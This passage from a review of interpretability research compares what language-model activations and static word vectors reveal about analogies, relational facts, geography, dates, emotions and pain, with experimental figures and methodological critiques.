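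The most direct test of how far averages go is in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, by Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026). They point out that a fixed table of counts can't be the full explanation, because each layer of a transformer reshapes the geometry depending on the context. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention), they took the average, over a large body of text, of how strongly one word attends to another. Using these averages in place of the real attention, they predicted how the mean activation of each word changes from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. Co-occurrence counts gave worse predictions. Average attention correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which may be why the counts explain as much as they do, but calculating it requires the trained model as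 well as the text.

Adler and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of open models, during training. Early on, they could replace every attention head with its average, and the model predicted real text just as well as before. At that stage, its attention used nothing about the particular context except which words were in it. The replacement began to make predictions worse around the time the models learned the copying that induction heads do, and the damage grew from then on.

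## Analogy tests, from the parallelogram model to transformers

An analogy question has three given words and a missing fourth, as in "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?" Word vectors became famous in 2013 because people could answer such questions by adding and subtracting them. Psychologists had proposed the same calculation forty years earlier, and interpretability researchers have since looked for it inside transformers.

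### A parallelogram of animals

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, treated concepts as points in a space. If A is to B as C is to D, the step from A to B should have the same length and direction as the step from C to D, so the four points form a parallelogram. The best answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" is then whatever lies closest to the ideal point

$$I = C + B - A.$$

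Their space came from ratings collected by Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate how different any two of 30 mammals were on a scale from 0 to 10. A scaling program then placed the animals in three dimensions so that the distances between them matched the ratings as closely as possible. The dimensions corresponded roughly to size, ferocity and resemblance to humans.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson asked 35 students 30 questions, such as whether *rat* is to *pig* as *goat* is to *chimpanzee*, *cow*, *rabbit* or *sheep*. The four options lay at different distances from the ideal point. Students made the nearest option (*cow* in this example) their first choice 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing, and the farthest less than 5 percent of the time.

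A second experiment used pairs of questions with the same ideal point. For example, "*gorilla* is to *deer* as *bear* is to what?" and "*beaver* is to *sheep* as *dog* is to what?" both lead to a point near *cow*. According to the model, people who see the same options should give the same answers to both. Their answers were similar, but the differences gave a chi-squared value of 109.7 with 60 degrees of freedom. Without the two worst comparisons it was 84.0 with 54, which would still happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. The parallelogram was a good approximation, but the answers also depended on the particular question.

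In the third experiment, 25 students learned about three invented animals, the bof, the dax and the zuk, purely from analogies. The bof's intended position was between the elephant and the camel, and several students described it as resembling a camel. The students' ratings of how different the invented animals were from real ones correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with distances from the intended positions.

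Rumelhart and Abrahamson did not consider the model general, and pointed out that the word *animal* has no obvious place in a space of animals. Still, in 1973 they had the rule and good evidence for it, but no way to get the space from text.

### Relations in text

Turney (2006), in *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, tested whether a program could learn relations from text alone. He used 374 multiple-choice analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In one question, the correct match for *mason* and *stone* is *carpenter* and *wood*.

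Turney's method, latent relational analysis (LRA), gives a vector to each *pair* of words. The vector's entries record how often the two words occur together in phrases of various forms. LRA finds these forms automatically and smooths the counts by singular value decomposition, as LSA does. It also substitutes synonyms, so that data on *traffic* and *road* can supplement data on *traffic* and *street*. LRA answers with the option whose vector is most similar to that of the pair in the question.

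| Who or what answered | SAT analogies correct |
|---|---|
| College-bound high school seniors | about 57% |
| LRA | 56% |
| Pair vectors with a fixed list of phrase forms | 47% |
| Best measure of similarity between single words | 35% |
| Random guessing | 20% |

LRA got 210 questions right and 160 wrong, according to Turney's *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis* (2005). It skipped the other four because the words in the question never occurred together in a phrase, even after substitution.

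By 2005, Latent Relational Analysis (LRA), a program that used only text statistics and a thesaurus, could match the average student on SAT analogies. But LRA did not use the offset method, which subtracts one word's vector from another's.

The 35 percent in the table shows how well a method can do using only similarity between single words. Such similarity is enough for what Turney calls near analogies, such as *mason* is to *stone* as *carpenter* is to *wood*, in which a mason resembles a carpenter and stone resembles wood. It doesn't help with far analogies, such as *traffic* is to *street* as *water* is to *riverbed*. The best-known tests of word vectors consist of near analogies, such as those between countries and their capitals, so a high score on them is less impressive than the same score on the SAT.

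### The offset method

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported that each relation has a characteristic offset and that *king* − *man* + *woman* gives a vector very close to *queen*. If the question is "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?", the method picks the word $x$ that maximizes

$$\cos(x,\ b - a + a^*).$$

The target $b - a + a^*$ is Rumelhart and Abrahamson's ideal point in different notation. The advance was to take the coordinates from text and allow any word in the vocabulary as the answer. The vectors were the input table of a recurrent neural network language model, so the result that made offsets famous was already about a language model, although only about its fixed word vectors.

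Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, then showed that simple counts contain the same relations. They built two sets of vectors from the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, one with word2vec and one by counting. Each count vector held a word's PMI with every possible neighbor in each of the four nearest positions, with negative values set to zero. This gave about 760,000 coordinates per word, nearly all of them zero, compared with 600 for word2vec.

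They also rewrote the formula. If all the word vectors have length 1, the offset method is equivalent to maximizing

$$\cos(x,b) - \cos(x,a) + \cos(x,a^*).$$

The method looks for a word similar to *king* and *woman* but not to *man*. One large term can dominate this sum. When the analogy was *London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to a missing word, the count vectors scored *Mosul* (0.244) above *Iraq* (0.217), because *Mosul* is so similar to *Baghdad*. Levy and Goldberg therefore tried multiplying the two positive terms and dividing by the negative one, which scored *Iraq* (0.259) above *Mosul* (0.236).

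They compared the two rules on two existing sets of questions. One has 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to what?" The other has 19,544 questions about both grammar and facts.

| Rule | Vectors | Grammar | Grammar and facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | word2vec | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Addition | counts | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| Multiplication | word2vec | 59.1% | 66.7% |
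| Multiplication | counts | 56.8% | 68.2% |

Levy and Goldberg concluded that the neural method preserves the patterns in the counts and is "not discovering novel patterns." The multiplication scores support this. With addition, though, the count vectors solved only about half as many grammar questions as word2vec, so word2vec's compressed vectors are better suited to the offset method.

PMI and the parallelogram rule were both available by the early 1990s, so researchers working on LSA could have discovered word-vector offsets. Apparently they didn't, since Levy and Goldberg knew of no one who had used arithmetic on count vectors to solve analogies.

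### The excluded words

In the standard test, the program may not answer with any of the three words in the question. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) showed that without this rule, the word closest to $b - a + a^*$ was $b$ itself in 93 percent of cases and $a^*$ in another 5 percent. Returning $b$ is like answering "*king*" when asked for the female counterpart of *king*.

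Levy and Goldberg's sum helps explain this. Suppose the question is "*debug* is to *debugging* as *scream* is to what?" and the cosines are as follows (the numbers are made up).

| Candidate | Cosine with *scream* | Cosine with *debug* | Cosine with *debugging* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *scream* | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| *screaming* | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

*Scream* scores highest because its cosine with itself is 1. Once the rule excludes it, *screaming* scores highest. If *screaming* is the nearest neighbor of *scream*, this would happen even if all cosines with *debug* and *debugging* were zero. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the offset contributed to it.

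Linzen measured the problem by testing methods that ignore or reverse the offset. Returning the nearest neighbor of $b$ correctly answered 70 percent of the questions about plurals, and even moving in the *opposite* direction from the offset correctly answered 45 percent of them.

Linzen also reversed the questions, which shouldn't affect accuracy if the offsets are consistent. Accuracy fell from 90 to 53 percent on common capitals and their countries, and from 69 to 17 percent on American cities and states. The drop on cities and states might be because many cities share a state, but that explanation doesn't apply to capitals, since each is paired with a different country.

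Linzen acknowledged that a person would also avoid repeating a word from the question. But in these tests the programmer supplies that rule, so avoiding repetition can't count as evidence about the vectors.

The offsets do contain some information about relations. With the same vectors, the standard method got 60 percent of answers right overall, 36 points more than choosing the nearest neighbor of $b$ and 29 points more than a method that ignored only $a$. It beat both baselines in every category. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, such as *bad* and *worst*, so the offset must account for much of the standard method's success there.

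The evidence supports a weaker claim, that word pairs with the same relation have partly similar offsets. If the offsets were equal, the target would coincide with the answer and there would be no need to exclude the input words. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared the parallelogram model with human judgments of how similar two relations are, and also found that the model worked better for some relations than for others.

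### Offsets inside a transformer

Researchers can look for offsets in a transformer's input table of fixed token vectors, as they did with earlier word vectors. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, a forum post, computes the average offset from countries to capitals in one such table. This average explains 18.6 percent of the variance for countries not used to compute it, compared with 0.25 percent for a random vector. As in word2vec, the offsets are partly similar but far from equal.

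A model might not use an offset that exists in its table. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for an offset that a model adds while answering a question. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the activation.

Merullo and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model. They gave it the capital of France as an example, asked for the capital of Poland, and converted the activation after each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. From layer 15 to layer 18, the top prediction was *Poland*. At layer 19, the feedforward part added a vector that changed the top prediction to *Warsaw*.

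Transformer layers always add their outputs, so the addition alone proves nothing. Merullo and colleagues tested whether the same vector works for other countries. They used nonsense prompts such as *table mug free China table mug free China table mug free*, which lead the model to predict *China* and do not hint at capitals. When they replaced the feedforward outputs of the last six layers with the vector from the Polish example, the top prediction became *Beijing*.

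Across all countries, the correct capital became the top prediction 21.3 percent of the time. A vector for capitalizing words succeeded in 53.5 percent of cases, and one for the past tense in 7.8 percent. The vectors also helped in cases where the correct answer did not reach first place, since the correct capital typically rose from about tenth place to third. Subtracting the capitalization vector produced lowercase words.

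These vectors have much the same limits as offsets between word vectors, which work badly for relations that are not one-to-one. Merullo and colleagues found no equivalent of the switch from *Poland* to *Warsaw* when they asked for a person's nationality, a country's language or the kind of animal something is. GPT-2 Medium answered more than 70 percent of the nationality and language questions correctly, so it must have used some other method. In GPT-J, a larger open model, only the capitalization vector worked well.

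Merullo and colleagues also found that the model uses this mechanism only when it has to recall something. If the prompt already included the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, *Warsaw* became the top prediction without *Poland* coming first. They then removed 24 of the feedforward parts from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 17 percent on questions that only required copying a color word from the prompt, and by 73 percent, to almost nothing, when the model also had to capitalize the word.

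The offset was already known from word-vector models, but its use for recall and not for copying is new, because a table of fixed vectors performs neither task.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests why offsets between whole activations can be unreliable. The activation for *boat* may also encode that the word is lowercase, starts with *b* and rhymes with *coat*, none of which helps relate boats to water. The paper argues that word2vec-style arithmetic works only in the part of the activation that represents meaning. Word2vec has less of this problem because it receives each word as a single symbol, without its spelling.

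### Relations that need more than an offset

An offset moves every subject by the same amount. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a more flexible rule,

$$o \approx W s + b.$$

For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", $s$ is the activation for *Miles Davis* at a middle layer, and $o$ is the final activation, from which the model predicts *trumpet*. If $W$ leaves $s$ unchanged, the rule only adds an offset. Other choices of $W$ can discard the differences between trumpeters and map them all to the same output, which an offset cannot do.

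Hernandez and colleagues computed $W$ from the model without training a probe. They took the derivative of $o$ with respect to $s$, averaged it over eight examples and scaled it up, because the raw estimate was too small. They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right.

For 48 percent of the relations, the rule predicted the same next token as the model for most subjects. A simple offset did worse. The same kind of rule also did worse when applied to the subject's vector from the input table, which suggests that the early layers first add information about the subject.

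The rule failed badly for some relations. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its predictions more than 6 percent of the time. Most of the worst cases were relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

They also tested whether changing $s$ changes the answer. Inverting the rule gives the change in $s$ that should turn *trumpet* into *guitar*. For a selection of relations, this edit worked about as well as inserting the activation of another subject with the desired answer, such as the guitarist Cat Stevens. This is much better evidence that the model uses the linear structure than a successful prediction alone.

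The rule can recover facts that the model does not output. In one test, when the prompts repeated a falsehood such as "The capital of England is Oslo," GPT-J gave the true answer only 2 percent of the time. Applying the rule to the activation for the subject (here, *England*) gave the true answer 54 percent of the time.

Hernandez and colleagues trace the idea of representing relations by matrices to Paccanaro and Hinton's work in 2001. Their own result extends that work and the offset method by showing which relations a model trained only to predict text handles in this way, and in which layers. For athletes and their sports, the rule worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then abruptly stopped working.

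### How often a fact must appear

Merullo later led *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, which linked these linear relations to word counts. The study took 25 factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues and searched the roughly two trillion tokens of OLMo's training text for about 10,000 names and other terms. It used the editing test to measure how linear each relation was, counting a score above 0.9 as nearly perfect.

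Reaching that level took, on average, about 1,000 joint occurrences of subject and object in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. How often the two occur together seems to matter more than how common either is, since the score correlated at 0.82 with the number of joint occurrences, 0.66 with the frequency of the subject and 0.59 with that of the object.

A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84 percent of the time, but its score on the editing test was 0.44. As with CEOs, the model can recall these facts even though nobody has found a linear rule for them.

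Conversely, the quality of a model's linear relations can help estimate how often terms occurred in its training text. A statistical model fitted to OLMo made such estimates for GPT-J that were within a factor of ten 65 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent when it used only GPT-J's accuracy and the probabilities GPT-J gave to the right answers.

The dependence on frequency extends a result from *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, which linked linear analogies in static vectors to how often words occur together. The thresholds are new, but they come from only three models. The larger models needed fewer examples, so the threshold may fall with model size.

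## Decoding experiments that use fixed word vectors as a baseline

When a probe trained on a language model's activations can predict the latitudes of held-out cities, researchers often conclude that the model represents location. Experiments with static word vectors show how much of this decoding is possible without a language model.

### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together." They ran LSA on samples of three to five million words from each of three American newspapers and computed the cosine between the vectors for every pair of 50 large US cities. They then used a scaling program, like the one used to make Rumelhart and Abrahamson's space of animals, to place the cities on a plane so that those with similar vectors were close together.

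The result correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Twenty-eight students from Memphis, who marked the same cities on an almost blank sheet, scored 0.56. When Louwerse and Zwaan looked at latitude and longitude separately, the students had correlations above 0.8 for each, much better than LSA.

Newspaper articles often begin with the name of a city and its state, so shared state names might explain the map. Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often the city names occur within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text. These counts gave a correlation of 0.32, similar to LSA's, but required about 250,000 times as much text. LSA needs less text because it also uses indirect evidence.

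This method never uses the true coordinates, so it can't distinguish the real map from one with north and south reversed. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) mentions this limitation and argues that map-like representations do not require spatial computation.

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues did use the true values in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015). They trained a logistic regression, which interpretability researchers would now call a probe, to predict facts in Freebase, an online knowledge base, from word2vec vectors. Their data covered 260 countries and 1,645 cities, some of which they set aside for testing.

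The word vectors predicted location more accurately than any other numerical property. In a ranking of all countries by latitude or longitude, the typical prediction missed the correct rank by 7 percent of the length of the list, compared with 30 percent for always guessing the average. Distances between the predicted positions of cities correlated with the real distances at 0.88. Cosines between the same vectors correlated with them at only 0.45 (ignoring the sign), so the vectors contain much more geographic information than their overall similarities show.

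The probe's successes and failures make sense if it depends on what people typically write about a place. Gupta and colleagues could predict countries' telephone codes, because those go by region, but not the numeric codes that an international standard assigns in roughly alphabetical order. Wealth per person was easier to predict than the total size of an economy, presumably because it has more influence on how people write about a country. The probe also placed the Pacific island of Nauru in the Indian Ocean, where Mauritius and the Seychelles are.

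*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) tested how well probes could predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from word2vec and from the early transformers GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. With a linear probe, the average error was 3,447 km for word2vec, 3,077 km for the large version of BERT and 4,498 km for GPT-2. With a small neural network as the probe, word2vec had the lowest error, at 2,612 km. Shuffling the coordinates among the cities raised the errors to about 7,000 or 8,000 km.

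Liétard and colleagues concluded that these language models contained limited geographic information, not much more than word2vec did. The amount of training text may have affected the comparison, since the word2vec vectors were trained on roughly thirty times as many words as BERT.

### Probing Llama-2 for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, repeated this kind of experiment with much larger models, mainly Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the model a name, such as *Caspian Sea* or *Dante Alighieri*, and recorded the activation at the name's last token. They then trained linear probes to predict where the place is or when the person died.

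They scored the probes with $R^2$, which compares the squared errors of the predictions with those of always guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted value, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1, predictions no better than predicting the average every time give 0, and worse ones give a negative number.

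Linear probes predicted the locations of 39,585 places around the world with an $R^2$ of 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 for the largest. For the death years of 37,539 historical figures, $R^2$ was 0.79 and 0.84. It was much lower for places within New York City, at 0.22 and 0.36. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

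Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or coherent representations of the real world. They concluded the latter, writing that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model."

But they didn't run their probes on word vectors, which are a good example of superficial statistics. They dismissed the earlier work on word vectors as covering only a few hundred well-known cities and finding fairly weak correlations. That describes Louwerse and Zwaan's study fairly, but they also applied it to Gupta and colleagues, who had 1,645 cities and a correlation of 0.88. They objected that the language models in Liétard and colleagues' study were small, which is true.

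They did recognize that a probe's predictions could look like a map even if the model had a separate direction for each country and no representation of distance. The probe could multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude and add up the results, which would put every town at the center of its country. The geography would then come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

To test for this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place in the missing country, they computed the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the smallest Llama-2 model, this share averaged 17 percent, compared with 7 percent when the country was included and 50 percent for random predictions. The probe tended to place the missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance.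 Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents location itself. They also found single neurons that track time or place, and changing the value of one of them changed the decade the model predicted for a song. A decoding baseline does not address that last result, because it comes from an intervention.

Researchers still interpret decoding results this way. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtract vectors for early texts from vectors for late ones to get a time direction, then order other texts along it. They present the results as further evidence for grounded representations of the world. They list only commercial neural models, so the study does not show whether fixed word vectors would do as well.

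### The same probes on averaged word vectors

Barenholtz used the same places and historical figures as Gurnee and Tegmark, the same split into training and test sets, and the same kind of linear probe. Barenholtz changed only the input, using static vectors from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, a later program of the same family. The vector for *Caspian Sea*, for instance, was the average of the vectors for *Caspian* and *sea*.

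These averages gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz reran the smallest Llama-2 model and got 0.87 and 0.78, very close to the published scores. So averaged word vectors explain about half of the variance, and the language model explains considerably more.

To see what such a probe might be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names varies with location. Names of eastern places are more similar to British spellings, such as *learnt* and *organising*, and names of western places to American words, such as *ucla* and *anaheim*. Names of southern places are more similar to *dengue* and *mozambican*. A weighted sum of many such associations predicts longitude or latitude fairly well, even though none of these words gives a coordinate.

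Llama-2's advantage over word vectors comes from its layers. Decoding from the average of a name's input embeddings gives an $R^2$ of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as with word vectors. By layer 24 of 32, the scores rise to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78.

### How far a country label goes

Knowing only which country each town is in can be enough to predict latitude with an $R^2$ above 0.88, without a detailed map. Suppose one country has towns at latitudes 0 and 2, and another has towns at 50 and 52. If we guess the average latitude of the correct country, every guess is off by one degree. The squared errors add up to 4, compared with 2,504 for always guessing the overall average of 26. $R^2$ is therefore 0.998, even though the guesses don't distinguish the northern town from the southern one in either country.

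Barenholtz calculated this score for the real data. An oracle (a predictor given the correct answer to part of the problem) was given each place's true country and predicted that country's average coordinates. Its $R^2$ was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model's score. An oracle given the century of each person's death scored 1.00 after rounding, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years.

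A map should also order places correctly within a country. To measure this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. The country oracle scores zero on this measure. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while GloVe scored 0.06 and 0.05. For year of death within centuries, no set of vectors scored above 0.12.

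Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. We expect richer word associations to help with this, since places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions.

A further test by Barenholtz is more favorable to the language models. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe could barely predict coordinates overall, with an $R^2$ of about 0.01, but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe did. For Llama-2, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe probably made little use of this information because distinguishing countries reduces the squared error much more than ordering places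 within them.

Barenholtz also removed whatever the word vectors could predict linearly, and the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of Llama-2's information about positions within countries is therefore not linearly available in averaged word vectors. This information goes beyond which country each place is in, but it could still come from better word associations, since texts about northern Italian towns mention the Alps.

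### Static vectors for identified places and people

An average of word vectors doesn't show which *Washington* a text is about. To see how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector. Training adjusts each article's vector to predict the other articles connected to it and the words around links to it. The state, the city and the president therefore have different vectors, but each vector is still fixed.

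The table below compares the results for the places and people that have such a vector. Half of the predictions were off by less than the median error.

| Vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
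| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2 at predicting year of death. They have about the same $R^2$ as Pythia on coordinates, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can offset many precise ones, and $R^2$ alone doesn't show how much more precise the language models usually are.

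The comparison also favors the article vectors. Barenholtz looked up the correct article for each item, whereas Llama-2 had to identify the place or person from the name alone. Wikipedia2Vec was also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the data. The comparison leaves out the 11 percent of places and 37 percent of people that have no article vector, and these are harder for the language models too.

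Barenholtz therefore treats the article vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are sufficient for most of the decoding once the place or person is known. Llama-2 may work differently, since two systems can support the same linear readout for different reasons. The success of the article vectors also fits the theory of co-occurrence on maps and timelines.

Decoding locations from a language model therefore extends the work of Louwerse and Zwaan and of Gupta and colleagues, with larger models adding precision. Decoding dates had less precedent. The earlier word-vector studies that Barenholtz cites decoded locations, populations and economic data. Gupta and colleagues had tried to predict when countries were founded and did worse than guessing the average, although they had dates for only 61 countries. Gurnee and Tegmark may well have been the first to decode when people died,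 even though static vectors turned out to contain much of the same information.

### Leaving out whole continents

A random test set contains new places from countries that also appear in the training set. Barenholtz also trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. The probes on static vectors and on language models all did worse than always predicting the average coordinates of the test places. For Llama-2, $R^2$ fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. The article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68.

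This is a harsh test, especially for longitude. When the Americas are missing, the probe must predict longitudes far outside the range of its training data, and its median error there for Llama-2 was 152 degrees. The model might have a consistent map in its own coordinates that the probe fails to convert into degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for single countries, where predictions were in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance, are consistent with this. Failure on a missing continent is therefore weak evidence against a map, but it undermines the argument that accurate probes demonstrate one.

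The language models generalized somewhat better than the static vectors when predicting time. When Barenholtz held out whole periods of history, $R^2$ was low for Llama-2 (0.19) and Pythia (0.11), but negative for all the static vectors.

### Emotions without emotion words

Claims about a model's internal states rest on the same kind of evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that directions in the activations of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicate which emotion a character in a story feels. To find directions for the emotions themselves and not just for words such as *desperate*, they had Claude write stories without the emotion's name or a direct synonym.

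Barenholtz points out that this rule removes the word itself but leaves related vocabulary in place. In one of the examples for *desperate*, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he is facing arrest. The words in this story tend to occur near *desperate* in other texts, so their static vectors still reflect that association.

The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about twelve emotions that another language model had written under the same instructions. Each emotion's direction was the average word vector of its stories minus the average for the others, after removing the main patterns of variation in neutral dialogues. These directions identified the correct emotion for 41 to 51 percent of stories on new topics, compared with about 8 percent for random guessing.

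Barenholtz then made directions using only the static vectors of the twelve emotion words, not stories. These directions still identified the correct emotion for 28 to 33 percent.

The same held for Reddit comments that people had labeled with 27 emotions. Removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81. Excluding emotion words is therefore a poor control for word associations.

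We can't tell from this how large Claude's advantage is, because Barenholtz could not test Claude and the word vectors on the same stories. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which a quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same, and averaged word vectors are of little use for these.

### Pain, and whose pain it is

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 open models. Their main data set has 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain and 100 controls, which include sentences about fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. Each sentence ends with "I feel:". The pain direction is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, again after removing the main patterns of variation in the controls.

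This direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00 on sentences not used to compute it. Barenholtz showed that averaged word vectors reach 0.85 to 0.88. An independent review had concluded that the separation does not depend on vocabulary, because counting keywords reaches only 0.73. But keyword counts, unlike word vectors, don't capture that different words can have similar associations.

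Word vectors also reproduce how the cosine between the pain and fear directions depends on the controls. In the language models, the cosine averages only 0.12 when the controls include sentences about fear, because subtracting them removes much of what pain and fear have in common. When Tagliabue and colleagues compared both pain and fear with neutral sentences instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. In GloVe, the same change raises it from 0.05 to 0.61.

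Word vectors barely separated pain from intense *positive* experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, but the directions from all 25 language models did separate them.

In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues themselves tested static vectors and confirmed that they separate pain from the controls. They then looked for results that static vectors would not reproduce. The clearest came from 420 short conversations. In some, the user mistreats the model, for example by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work, while in others the user suffers, from grief or a broken arm.

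| Vectors | Mistreatment of the model | Suffering of the user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 language models, average | +0.43 | −0.60 | +1.03 |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | +0.18 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| word2vec | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| fastText | +0.04 | +0.48 | −0.44 |

The numbers are positions along the pain direction, measured in standard deviations. In all 25 language models, mistreatment of the model is higher along this direction than the user's suffering. In the static vectors, the difference is small or reversed.

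Grammatical person also affects the language models' results. Changing the pain sentences from "I" to "he," "she" or "they" lowers their average position from +0.84 to −0.07 in the language models, but raises it from +0.72 to +1.02 with GloVe.

Tagliabue and colleagues infer that statistical correlations between words can't explain these results. That inference is too strong, because averaged static vectors capture only some of those correlations. Averaging discards word order, so the vectors contain little information about who is insulting whom.

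Tagliabue and colleagues get their best evidence by rewriting the conversations so that the users aim the insults at themselves. "You're an idiot," for example, becomes "I'm an idiot." The vocabulary is almost unchanged, but the activations move lower along the pain direction in at least 22 of the 25 models for each kind of mistreatment. The models must therefore represent who the target is, which depends on context and has no counterpart in work on averaged word vectors. It is less clear whose pain the direction represents. The activations were recorded just before the model replies, and the researchers acknowledge that the direction may track the pain of whoever speaks next.

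## Comparisons with human ratings on scales such as good to bad

Researchers test whether vectors contain people's associations with a word, such as how soft a piano is or how masculine a steak is, by comparing the vectors with the average ratings of many people. Unlike latitudes and dates, these associations have no correct values that a researcher can look up.

### Three factors behind many scales

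People's ratings of words on the many scales of Osgood's semantic differential are highly redundant. Words rated as soft also tend to be rated as kind, and words rated as strong tend to be rated as large.

Osgood and colleagues applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain why ratings on different scales rise and fall together. They repeatedly found the same three factors: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation accounted for most of the variation. Studies in dozens of cultures found the same factors, so three numbers per word predict much of the variation in its ratings on all the other scales.

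Emotion researchers use three similar scales: valence (how pleasant something is), arousal (how exciting it is) and dominance (how much power or control it suggests). They publish ratings, called affective norms, for thousands of words.

### Estimating the ratings from text

Collecting norms is slow and expensive, so researchers tried to estimate them from word counts. Turney and Littman (2003), in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, scored words by their association with a few clearly positive words, such as *good*, and a few clearly negative ones, such as *bad*. One version measured association by the cosine between LSA vectors:

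$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_{p\,\in\,\text{positive}} \cos(w,p) \;-\! \sum_{n\,\in\,\text{negative}} \cos(w,n).$$

If all vectors have length 1, each cosine is a dot product, so the score equals $w \cdot \left(\sum p - \sum n\right)$. This is the word's position along a direction from the negative words to the positive ones. A concept direction made from opposites was therefore in use with LSA ten years before word2vec.

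The LSA scores, computed from about ten million words of text, correlated at 0.65 with human labels of positive or negative for 3,596 words. Scores that used PMI instead of cosines correlated at 0.61 with the same amount of text and at 0.83 with 100 billion words.

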